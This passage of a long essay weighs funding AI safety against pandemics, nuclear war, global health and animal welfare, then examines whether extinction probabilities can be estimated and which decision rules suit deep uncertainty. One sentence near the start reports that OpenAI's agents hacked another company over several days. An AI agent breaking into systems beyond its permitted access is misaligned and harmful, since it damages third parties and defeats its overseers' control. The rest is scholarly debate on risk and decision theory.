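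Defenders reply that AI companies would have found staff and investors anyway. If safety-minded people had stayed away, development might have been almost as fast and less careful. This reply is hard to test, and it suits people who have grown rich at those companies. A better reply is that many projects carry little of this danger. Campaigning for legal limits does not make models more capable, and neither does outside scrutiny. For example, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety lab that Coefficient Giving funds, helped independently investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, over several days.

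That safety projects might backfire is therefore a reason to choose them carefully, especially when the work also improves a company's products. Someone who agrees with Barnett that delay leads to more deaths may not regard faster development as a harm.

### Rival causes

Pandemic prevention is attractive for many of the same reasons as AI safety and receives less philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026, compared with the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety. On Ord's estimates, AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but this funder gives it nearly seven times as much money. If a 1% increase in spending removes the same share of either risk, the next dollar does about twice as much good on pandemics. Counting government spending on public health could shrink or eliminate that advantage.

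Nuclear war is a more familiar danger than AI, but most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Spending $1 billion to prevent a war that would kill one billion people would save as many lives as the health charities only if it lowered the chance of that war by 1 in 5,000, eight times the reduction that AI safety needs. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that humanity's survival matters most has a further reason to put preventing extinction first.

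Global health can probably absorb large sums more easily than AI safety can. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its grants to grow from $418 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving thinks the value of extra money falls more slowly for these grants than for the rest of its health and welfare work, partly because delivering medicines and nets is easier to expand than research or advocacy. It also has a reason to spend on health soon, because if the arrival of advanced AI goes well, the world may become so rich that far fewer people need such help.

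Comparing causes by human lives leaves out animals. Some models that include them rank campaigns to free hens from cages equal to or above most work on existential risk. That ranking depends on how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a person's, which forecasts about AI can't settle.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

AI already causes harm through biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this appeal and responds to it. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that dramatic talk of extinction diverts attention from who gains and loses from AI. They think it also obscures other large dangers, such as drug-resistant infections, and they distrust technology leaders who guide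 the ethical debate while profiting from AI.

Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously too. They object to expected-value arguments about future generations because the calculated value is so large that it outweighs any violation of rights today. They also suspect that such calculations neglect slower routes to disaster. For instance, human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. A longtermist could accept this point and fund work on democracy, much as MacAskill and Assadi recommend.

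Loi and colleagues show the influence of people worried about extinction by citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research and a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI. These examples show that such people have money and access. To show that they crowd out work on present harms, we would also need to know what the senator or the funder would otherwise have done about those harms.

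*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues the opposite, that concern about one danger from AI usually goes with concern about others. The best test so far is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

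Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential threats, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

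Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. All four groups in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

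One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and no evidence about the effects on budgets or laws. A participant can rate both kinds of danger as very serious, but foundations have limited money to divide between them, and parliaments have limited time to debate AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and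 regulators' attention remain an open question.

Coefficient Giving expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it through GiveWell, according to The Next Web (2026), so its spending on AI safety and on global health rose together. This is slight evidence that funding one need not take money from the other. But Loi and colleagues are mainly concerned about work that holds companies to account for what AI does now, and growth in health grants doesn't show whether that work has lost money. Whether a law helps with both present harms and existential risk depends largely on what it covers. Mandatory independent testing could expose both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, but a law covering only the most powerful models wouldn't help someone refused a loan by a simple scoring program.

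## Refusing to assign a probability

A donor who compares AI safety with mosquito nets by expected value needs a probability of AI catastrophe, but some critics refuse to give any. Some think nobody has a sound method for estimating it. Others hold that nobody can predict a future that depends on discoveries not yet made, or that probability is the wrong tool for such events. These objections weaken different parts of the case for putting AI first.

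### Looking for a method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic that an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is right, and argue that all three fail. The forecaster could appeal to past cases, to a reliable theory or to a good personal record.

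A car insurer predicts accidents from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for cars the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, citing the philosopher Alan Hájek, adds that people who treat probability as personal belief have the same problem. Someone who thinks of AI as a new technology that might go wrong will start from a different probability than someone who thinks of it as an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and no principle settles which description to use.

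A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can infer from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but this assumption is much less secure than those about asteroids and has no bearing on whether people would lose control. Carlsmith's six steps don't provide one either, since they too rest on judgement.

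One reader of the essay pointed out that it is also unclear what such a probability would measure. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to stop it. But AI exists only because people build it, and the companies that make it more capable also try to make it more controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast of 5% might therefore allow for a lot of safety work or very little, and a donor deciding whether to fund more of that work needs to know which.

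### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions gives little reason to trust a forecaster's probability of AI extinction, because forecasters haven't proved themselves on anything close to it. Likewise, few people would believe someone who had predicted many elections correctly and then announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

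They add that even a long record can hide a habit of overestimating rare events. The logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, gives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster assigned to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster gives it 1%. The event almost certainly won't happen, and the penalty will then be only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A 70% forecast on an ordinary question gets a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.2 if it doesn't, so the small penalty for overestimating a rare event is easily lost among the others. Underestimates can bring far larger penalties. If the rare event does happen, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero.

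Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters to show how hard it is to detect overestimates of small probabilities. F always knows and reports the true probability. G does the same, but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred. It would take about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% confident that F would have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which penalises the square of the error, it would take about a trillion.

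They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect G's habit by observation, because an examiner can look at the rare events separately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be only about 5%, so the examiner would have good reason to think they were too high. It would be harder to find 300 rare events similar enough to an AI takeover for us to learn anything about AI from the result. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a stronger objection than the mathematics of scoring.

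Scoring forecasts may also encourage high numbers. A forecaster who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally plausible will do best on average by reporting the mean, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median of a forecaster's range may better match what people mean by a true belief. But the mean is the right figure for comparing causes, because expected value depends on it.

The machine-learning researcher Masrani, in *A case against strong longtermism*, would keep such numbers but compare them only with other subjective probabilities. He objects to comparing made-up figures with real data. A funder could then rank AI against engineered pandemics, but not against programmes tested in trials. The rule is hard to apply because GiveWell's figures also contain many judgements, and it is of little use to a donor choosing between AI safety and mosquito nets.

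### Doubt about high and low estimates

A staff member at the prediction platform Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. Words like "likely" also mean different things to different people. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to common phrases about likelihood, their answers varied widely.

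Numbers can also reveal that a person's beliefs conflict, as an example from the same reply happens to show. Someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. The reply presents this as a reasonable set of beliefs, but the chance of the attack happening and extinction following is

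0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. That is ten times the person's estimate for extinction by any route, so at least one of the numbers has to change. Someone who had called all these events "unlikely" would probably never have noticed.

The reply also defends forecasts of events with few precedents. On 15 December 2021 the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets still called an invasion unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was a success, but invasions have many precedents, unlike human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts about AI's performance or economic effects, which people can check within a few years.

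Another reader objected that if forecasts of AI extinction are unreliable, low ones are as unreliable as high ones. The Cosmos Institute's main complaint also applies to both, since neither survival nor extinction would disprove an estimate of 30% or 0.01%. The institute also rejects the investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of zero, because an event can still happen even if it never has before.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high risk estimate. That may be right for governments, but it doesn't help a donor choose between safety research and mosquito nets, since neither need restrict anyone. Their argument is about public policy, and they accept that forecasts may be useful to private decision-makers. If they are right about the methods used to estimate the risk, a donor should distrust any conclusion that depends on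 whether the risk is 0.4% or 4%. But poor estimates would give the donor no new reason to think the risk is small.

### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

Better methods might not help if the future depends on knowledge that doesn't yet exist. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. Anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. It follows from these claims that nobody can predict the course of history.

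In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani uses this argument against predictions about superintelligence and the far future. The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar view in an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. He points out that nobody forecasting energy supplies in 1900 would have included nuclear power, because radioactivity was a very recent discovery. Even someone who somehow knew nuclear power was coming might have concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they could not have foreseen the environmental movement that would turn people against it.

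Masrani and Deutsch both think some predictions are legitimate. Masrani accepts those based on laws of nature, which hold everywhere and always. Astronomers can use the law of gravitation, for example, to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. But trends can stop at any time. A child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks Greaves and MacAskill make this kind of mistake when they multiply the number of lives per century by thousands or millions of centuries. Deutsch thinks a legitimate prediction needs a good explanation, one that is hard to change without spoiling it. He accepts a calculation of the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but rejects Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century.

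Popper's claim about knowledge is convincing, but it doesn't show that probabilities are useless. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because that would take a grandmaster's skill, but can still predict losing. In a 2011 talk, Deutsch said that probability does not apply to such questions at all, and that attempts to predict the unknowable are biased towards bad outcomes. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, which summarises the talk, notes that it is hard to see how anyone could know the direction of the bias without some idea of the right answer.

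Trends can also be more useful than Masrani's examples suggest. Even the Cosmos Institute, which opposes assigning a probability to extinction, praises researchers who bet early on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that AI improves as developers use more data and computing power. Those bets concerned the next few years and could have failed, so they only weakly support predictions about the next thousand years.

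Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, objected that people plan for climate change even though it depends on future technology and politics. Masrani replies that climate models rest on physical laws. But forecasts of future emissions do not, so climate scientists make conditional predictions about how much the Earth will warm if emissions follow a certain path. Popper explicitly allowed predictions of this form. Someone could likewise predict that if companies build systems far more capable than people and cannot reliably control the systems' goals, people will probably lose power to them. Narayanan and Kapoor essentially ask whether anyone has a good enough theory to support such a prediction.

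Masrani also makes a mathematical argument that the expected value of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. Someone might, for instance, shout any whole number. One commenter replied that the same reasoning would prevent a host from estimating how many guests will come to a Christmas party. The host can count guests and ignore what they might shout, and a forecaster can ask only whether humanity will survive. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson takes a different version of the worry more seriously, namely that extremely good and bad outcomes may be likely enough that the possible values of the future have no average. Wilkinson proposes extending expected value theory to handle this.

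If the Popperian argument did rule out probabilities, it would undermine nearly all long-range planning, including pensions and pandemic defences. It would also weaken Deutsch's own advice to create knowledge faster because only knowledge can save civilisation. He supports this by arguing that past civilisations died for lack of knowledge and none from too much science. But if the likely effects of unknown discoveries can't be judged, no one can be confident that they will protect people more than they endanger them.

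A more moderate view is that our predictions become less reliable the further ahead we look. The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future* allows guesses about the consequences of our actions over a hundred years, or perhaps a thousand, but not over a billion. On this view, the argument from the size of the future is much weaker, but the danger to people now alive would still count, because the estimates that matter most to them concern the next few decades.

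### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

Economists have long distinguished dangers with known odds from dangers without them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down in a given year, but knows roughly how many will. An entrepreneur launching a new kind of product has no such figures.

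John Maynard Keynes went further the same year, arguing that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people sometimes can't even say which of two probabilities is greater, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* reports. He later wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters as a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time. Keynes added that people still have to act, so they do their best to overlook this awkward fact.

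The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived the distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They focus on situations where people cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is. One of their examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers gave him very different probabilities, and he called it fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he didn't know.

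A probability of 50% can hide very different states of knowledge. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin illustrated this with three tennis matches. In one, a spectator knows that the players are equally good. In another, the spectator has never heard of either player. In the last, the spectator knows that one player is much better but not which. The spectator might say 50% each time, but has solid evidence for that number only in the first match. With imprecise credences, the spectator could record the difference by giving exactly 50% for the equal players and a range from near 0% to near 100% for the unknown players.

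### The betting argument

Defenders of ordinary probabilities reply that people who act under uncertainty are in effect betting, and that without probabilities they will bet badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose someone thinks there is a 51% chance that an event will happen and a 51% chance that it won't. They should be willing to pay $0.51 each for two tickets, one worth $1 if the event happens and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets would cost them $1.02 and pay $1 whatever happens.

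The same thing can happen whenever someone's credences break the rules of probability. A bookmaker can always find a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee them a loss. No such set exists if their credences are "coherent", meaning that they obey the rules.

The bookmaker can do nothing to people who refuse to bet, but some choices are hard to refuse. A commenter on *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* imagines setting the odds on an event and forcing someone to take one side or the other. As the odds change, that person will eventually switch sides, and the commenter takes the odds at which they switch to reveal the probability they assign to the event. A donor with $1 billion is in a similar position, because even keeping the money is a choice.

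Coherence still isn't enough to determine which number is right. A person who gives extinction a 99% chance and survival 1% is coherent, and so is a person who gives them 0.001% and 99.999%. The argument can expose conflicts like the one in the cyberattack example, but it can't show that 5% is a better estimate than 0.05%.

Avoiding a guaranteed loss doesn't require a single probability unless someone forces the bet. Suppose a person will pay at most $1 for a ticket worth $100 if an event happens, and at most $90 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. These prices fit any probability from 1% to 10%. The two tickets together cost no more than $91 and pay exactly $100, so no bookmaker can use them to guarantee the person a loss. If someone forces the person to take one side of the bet, the price at which they switch sides may be an arbitrary choice within the range. The philosopher Isaac Levi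 held that refusing to give a definite probability can reflect a clear judgement that the evidence doesn't justify one.

Leonard Savage, one of the main architects of modern decision theory, also saw limits to it. As Walker mentions to Deutsch, Savage thought it made sense only in "small worlds", where people can work out the possible consequences of their choices before acting. The arrival of AI more capable than humans hardly meets that condition.

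### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a set of choices that seem reasonable to many people but fit no single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version in which an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one marble, and each of the following bets pays $100 if it wins.

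| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B, and also prefer D to C. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. Let b be the probability of drawing a blue marble. Anyone who prefers A to B because it is more likely to win must think that

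b < 1/3,

which means fewer than 30 blue marbles. Bet C loses only if the marble is blue, so its chance of winning is 1 − b. Anyone who prefers D to C for the same reason must think that

2/3 > 1 − b, or b > 1/3,

which means more than 30 blue marbles. No value of b satisfies both conditions. But an imprecise credence of 0 to 2/3 for blue makes sense of the choices, if people dislike relying on odds they don't know.

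A defender of single probabilities can reply that the choices are common but mistaken. Bets B and C together always pay $100, and so do A and D. Suppose someone who holds B and C pays $1 to exchange B for A, and another $1 to exchange C for D. They have spent $2 and still have a certain $100. But a person who notices that B and C together carry no uncertainty can decline to trade. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* likewise argues that people can make Ellsberg's choices by a method that never exposes them to a sure loss.

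A simpler explanation for the choices may be that people suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, in which case they could still be using ordinary probabilities. Some experiments have also found Ellsberg's pattern to be less common than economists had thought. Even so, the urn example shows that someone can refuse to name a single probability without being confused. AI is a much harder case, like an urn where nobody knows what is inside or even how many marbles it holds.

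A donor can refuse to give a single number for the risk of extinction and still reach a decision. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work would remove one hundredth of that risk, and the best health charities would save 200,000 lives with the same money. The safety work would save more present lives in expectation if the risk is above 0.25%, so a donor who is sure only that it lies between 1% and 10% can still rank AI safety first. But if the evidence supports nothing narrower than 0.01% to 10%, the safety work would save anywhere from 8,000 to 8 million lives in expectation. The charities then rank first at the low end of the range and AI safety at the high end, and the donor needs another rule for choosing.

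## Choosing when the probability is unknown or very small

People who refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe still have to decide what to do about AI. They can use decision rules that require no probability, or only a range of probabilities. Most of these rules favour caution, but only if caution is itself safe.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a government can either restrain the development of very powerful AI or let it proceed. In the invented figures below, zero stands for the world as it is now.

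| | AI is safe | AI is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | −10 | −10 |
| Proceed | +50 | −1,000 |

If p is the probability that AI is not safe, the expected value of proceeding is

50 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 50 − 1,050p.

The value of proceeding equals the −10 of restraint when 1,050p = 60, so the break-even probability is about 5.7%. At Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, proceeding is worth −2.5 and is better than restraint. At 10%, it is worth −55, and restraint is better.

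Defenders of expected value can use this result against people who won't name a probability. A government that lets AI proceed acts as if it puts the danger below 5.7%, and one that restrains AI acts as if it puts the danger higher. The government can't stay neutral, because companies will proceed if it does nothing. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell goes further in a comment on *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, arguing that refusing to assign a probability to something effectively gives it no weight.

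That is true of people who leave a danger out of their plans because they can't measure it, but not of people who prepare for the worst without asking how likely it is. Someone might also act as if the danger is above 5.7% without believing it is, because they think nobody has the right to endanger others and so favour restraint at any probability. Still, the calculation makes the question easier, because a government only needs to know whether p is above the break-even point. That point depends on the payoffs, and would fall to 0.6% if a catastrophe were worth −10,000 instead of −1,000.

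### Cautious rules

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of restraint is −10 and the worst outcome of proceeding is −1,000, so maximin favours restraint. It would still favour restraint if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, or if safe AI were worth 50 million instead of 50.

Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result the decision-maker could have had. A government that chooses restraint has a regret of 60 if AI is safe, and one that proceeds has a regret of 990 if it is not. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, so it also favours restraint.

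Now suppose the government has an imprecise credence, and the evidence supports any probability from 0.1% to 20%. Proceeding is worth about 49 at the low end and −160 at the high end. Restraint is worth −10 throughout, so it is better than proceeding only at the higher probabilities, and the range doesn't determine which option to choose.

The government could break the deadlock by comparing the lowest expected value of each option. This again favours restraint, whose lowest value is −10, compared with −160 for proceeding. Mogensen (2019) objects in *Maximal cluelessness* that rationality may permit such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it. A more flexible rule takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. This rule favours proceeding if the lowest value gets less than about 28% of the weight, but the evidence doesn't determine what the weight should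 be.

### When restraint is dangerous too

Restraint may not be safe, because a less careful rival might build the dangerous system first, or a pandemic that AI could have stopped might kill billions. If disaster strikes anyway, a government that chose restraint loses the 1,000 as well as the 10 it gave up by choosing restraint.

| | Neither choice ends in disaster | Only proceeding does | Only restraint does | Both do |
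|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | −10 | −10 | −1,010 | −1,010 |
| Proceed | +50 | −1,000 | +50 | −1,000 |

Maximin now favours proceeding, because its worst outcome, −1,000, is slightly better than the worst outcome of restraint, −1,010. Minimax regret also favours proceeding, because its largest regret is still 990, while the largest regret from restraint is now 1,060, in the case where only restraint ends in disaster. Both rules would switch to favouring proceeding even if the chance of a disaster under restraint were only one in a trillion.

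Expected value is much less sensitive. If restraint carries a 2% chance of disaster, its expected value is −30, and the break-even probability for proceeding rises from 5.7% to 7.6%. Supporters of the cautious rules can say that people should leave far-fetched disasters out of the table, but deciding which disasters are far-fetched requires a judgement about probability.

The precautionary principle, which many environmental laws and treaties include, has a similar difficulty. In the weak version adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Almost anyone can accept this, including people who maximise expected value, but it leaves open how much to do. The stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a risky activity.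 In the first table, this means restraint until developers show AI is safe. In the second, restraint is also risky, so the principle rules out both courses if nobody can prove either safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made this objection.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, which applies maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. The condition about gains may not hold for AI, since someone dying of a disease that AI could cure would care a great deal about them. And if restraint can end in disaster, it doesn't guarantee an outcome that people could be content with.

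### Good enough in most futures

Engineers and policy analysts who face deep uncertainty often use another approach, robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then picking the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. *Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the version developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In one study of climate policy, RAND researchers ran a computer model with 1,611 combinations of assumptions and looked for conditions under which a carbon tax would work better with subsidies for new technology than alone.

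In the AI example, the result depends on what counts as good enough. If any expected value above −100 is good enough, restraint is satisfactory at all probabilities from 0.1% to 20%, while proceeding is satisfactory only up to about 14%, so this standard favors restraint. If the standard is to do no worse than today, restraint never meets it and proceeding meets it up to about 4.8%, which favors proceeding.

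The rule may also rely on the kind of probabilities its supporters want to avoid. Saying that an option does well on *most* of the range requires a way to measure the range. If every percentage point counts equally, restraint has the higher expected value on about 72% of the range. But if every doubling of the probability counts equally, proceeding has the higher expected value on about 76% of it. Choosing between these measures looks much like deciding which probabilities are more likely to be right.

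Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer. If the evidence is so poor that a range is the right response, no number within the range is the correct one, and measuring the range does not express a view about which number is correct. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. The answer also does not help analysts who count possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

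They defend the focus on good-enough results by comparing the probabilities in the range to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each voter can vote for only one option, offering two versions of the mix can split the majority and let the tax win. Letting voters approve every option they find acceptable avoids this problem, as long as adding an option does not change what they find acceptable.

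Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard to the usual one, which compares each option with the best available. A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better, because a planet too hot for life would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. A government that mainly aims to avoid ruin has good reason to use such a rule, but it still has to decide how much it will give up to do so.

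### Not knowing which act is better

The effects people can identify may be a small part of what their choices cause. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds, so some of them conceive a different child. Those children's actions will probably matter far more than the help did. These effects are unlikely to cancel out, because the size of a sum of independent random effects tends to grow with the square root of their number.

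Greaves thinks such unforeseeable effects don't prevent us from choosing. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. These effects therefore don't change the difference in expected value between helping and walking past.

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for the harder cases, where we have reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Mosquito nets save children's lives, which could make the population larger or smaller, and it is hard to say which would be better. Restraining AI could likewise give researchers time to make it safe or give the lead to less careful developers. If a person's credences are imprecise, some of the probabilities in their range will favour one act and some the other. That might mean that both acts are permissible,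 but people find these choices much more troubling than choices between two equally good options, where they can happily pick at random. Greaves tentatively suggests that in such cases there may be no fact about which acts are permissible.

Mogensen argues for a more radical conclusion, that a donor who cares equally about everyone, including future people, may choose either the Against Malaria Foundation or Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The argument uses the maximality rule, under which a donor must avoid an option only if another has greater expected value on every probability in the donor's range. Nobody knows whether the foundation's bed nets raise or lower the risk of extinction, and a change in that risk of even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the lives the nets save, so neither charity has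 greater expected value on every probability.

Mogensen expects much the same result for attempts to prevent extinction, including work on AI, because there is so little evidence that they succeed. Suppose that, for all a donor knows, $1 billion of AI safety work could lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points or raise it by 0.001. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the expected result is between 10 billion lives saved and 1 billion lost. Assuming a larger future doesn't settle whether the work does more good than harm, because it multiplies both figures. If Mogensen is right, donors may put AI first but have no duty to.

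The argument depends on premises that Mogensen does not claim to prove. He cannot show that a rational person's credences must spread so widely, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are correct. The maximality rule also has the awkward consequence that a person can pass up a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone has almost no idea whether a claim is true and is offered two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule lets the person turn down each one.

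Recent work adds the problem of "unawareness", in which people fail to think of a possible outcome. In the AI example, the table might lack a whole column. Some writers conclude that we have no reason to consider most projects good, bad or neutral for the far future. One hopeful idea is that options which work well in every future we can imagine will also tend to avoid disaster in the others, but Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure whether to endorse it. Another idea is to assume that unimagined effects favour neither side, like the effects of helping the old lady. This is less convincing for AI, because building a new kind of intelligence seems more likely to produce surprises than holding back, and nobody knows whether the surprises would be good.

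One reply is to act on a best guess. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) treats complex cluelessness as having fragile credences, which further evidence could easily change. Fragility is a reason to do more research before making an irreversible choice, but people can still compare expected values in the meantime.

Greaves also points out that many everyday choices, such as whether to have children, have strong reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Most people manage to choose, and we would worry about someone who never could. Perhaps donors should be equally relaxed about choosing a cause. But people who put AI first claim that their choice is better than every alternative, and parents don't usually claim that about having children. The problem is most serious for arguments based on the far future, because a donor who counts only people now alive can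 ignore most of the effects that Mogensen describes.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

The worse a catastrophe would be, the lower the probability needed to justify restraint. If the value of unsafe AI in the first table were −1 billion, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 17 million. People who value the far future may think the loss is much greater, and many critics suspect that the reasoning is flawed when such small chances determine the whole decision.

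Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Even at one chance in a quadrillion, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. One reply is that larger promises are harder to believe. If the chance that the mugger will keep his promise falls as fast as the reward rises, a larger promise is no more attractive than a smaller one.

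Even so, a good rule for avoiding such bargains is surprisingly hard to find. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years with probability 0.999 instead, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

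Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory favours giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. A timid theory sometimes allows people to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a reward to avoid a slight fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

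Maximizing expected value is reckless unless value has an upper limit, but such a limit has odd results too. If the world's total value were already close to the limit, ending extreme poverty would add only trivial value, merely because many wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

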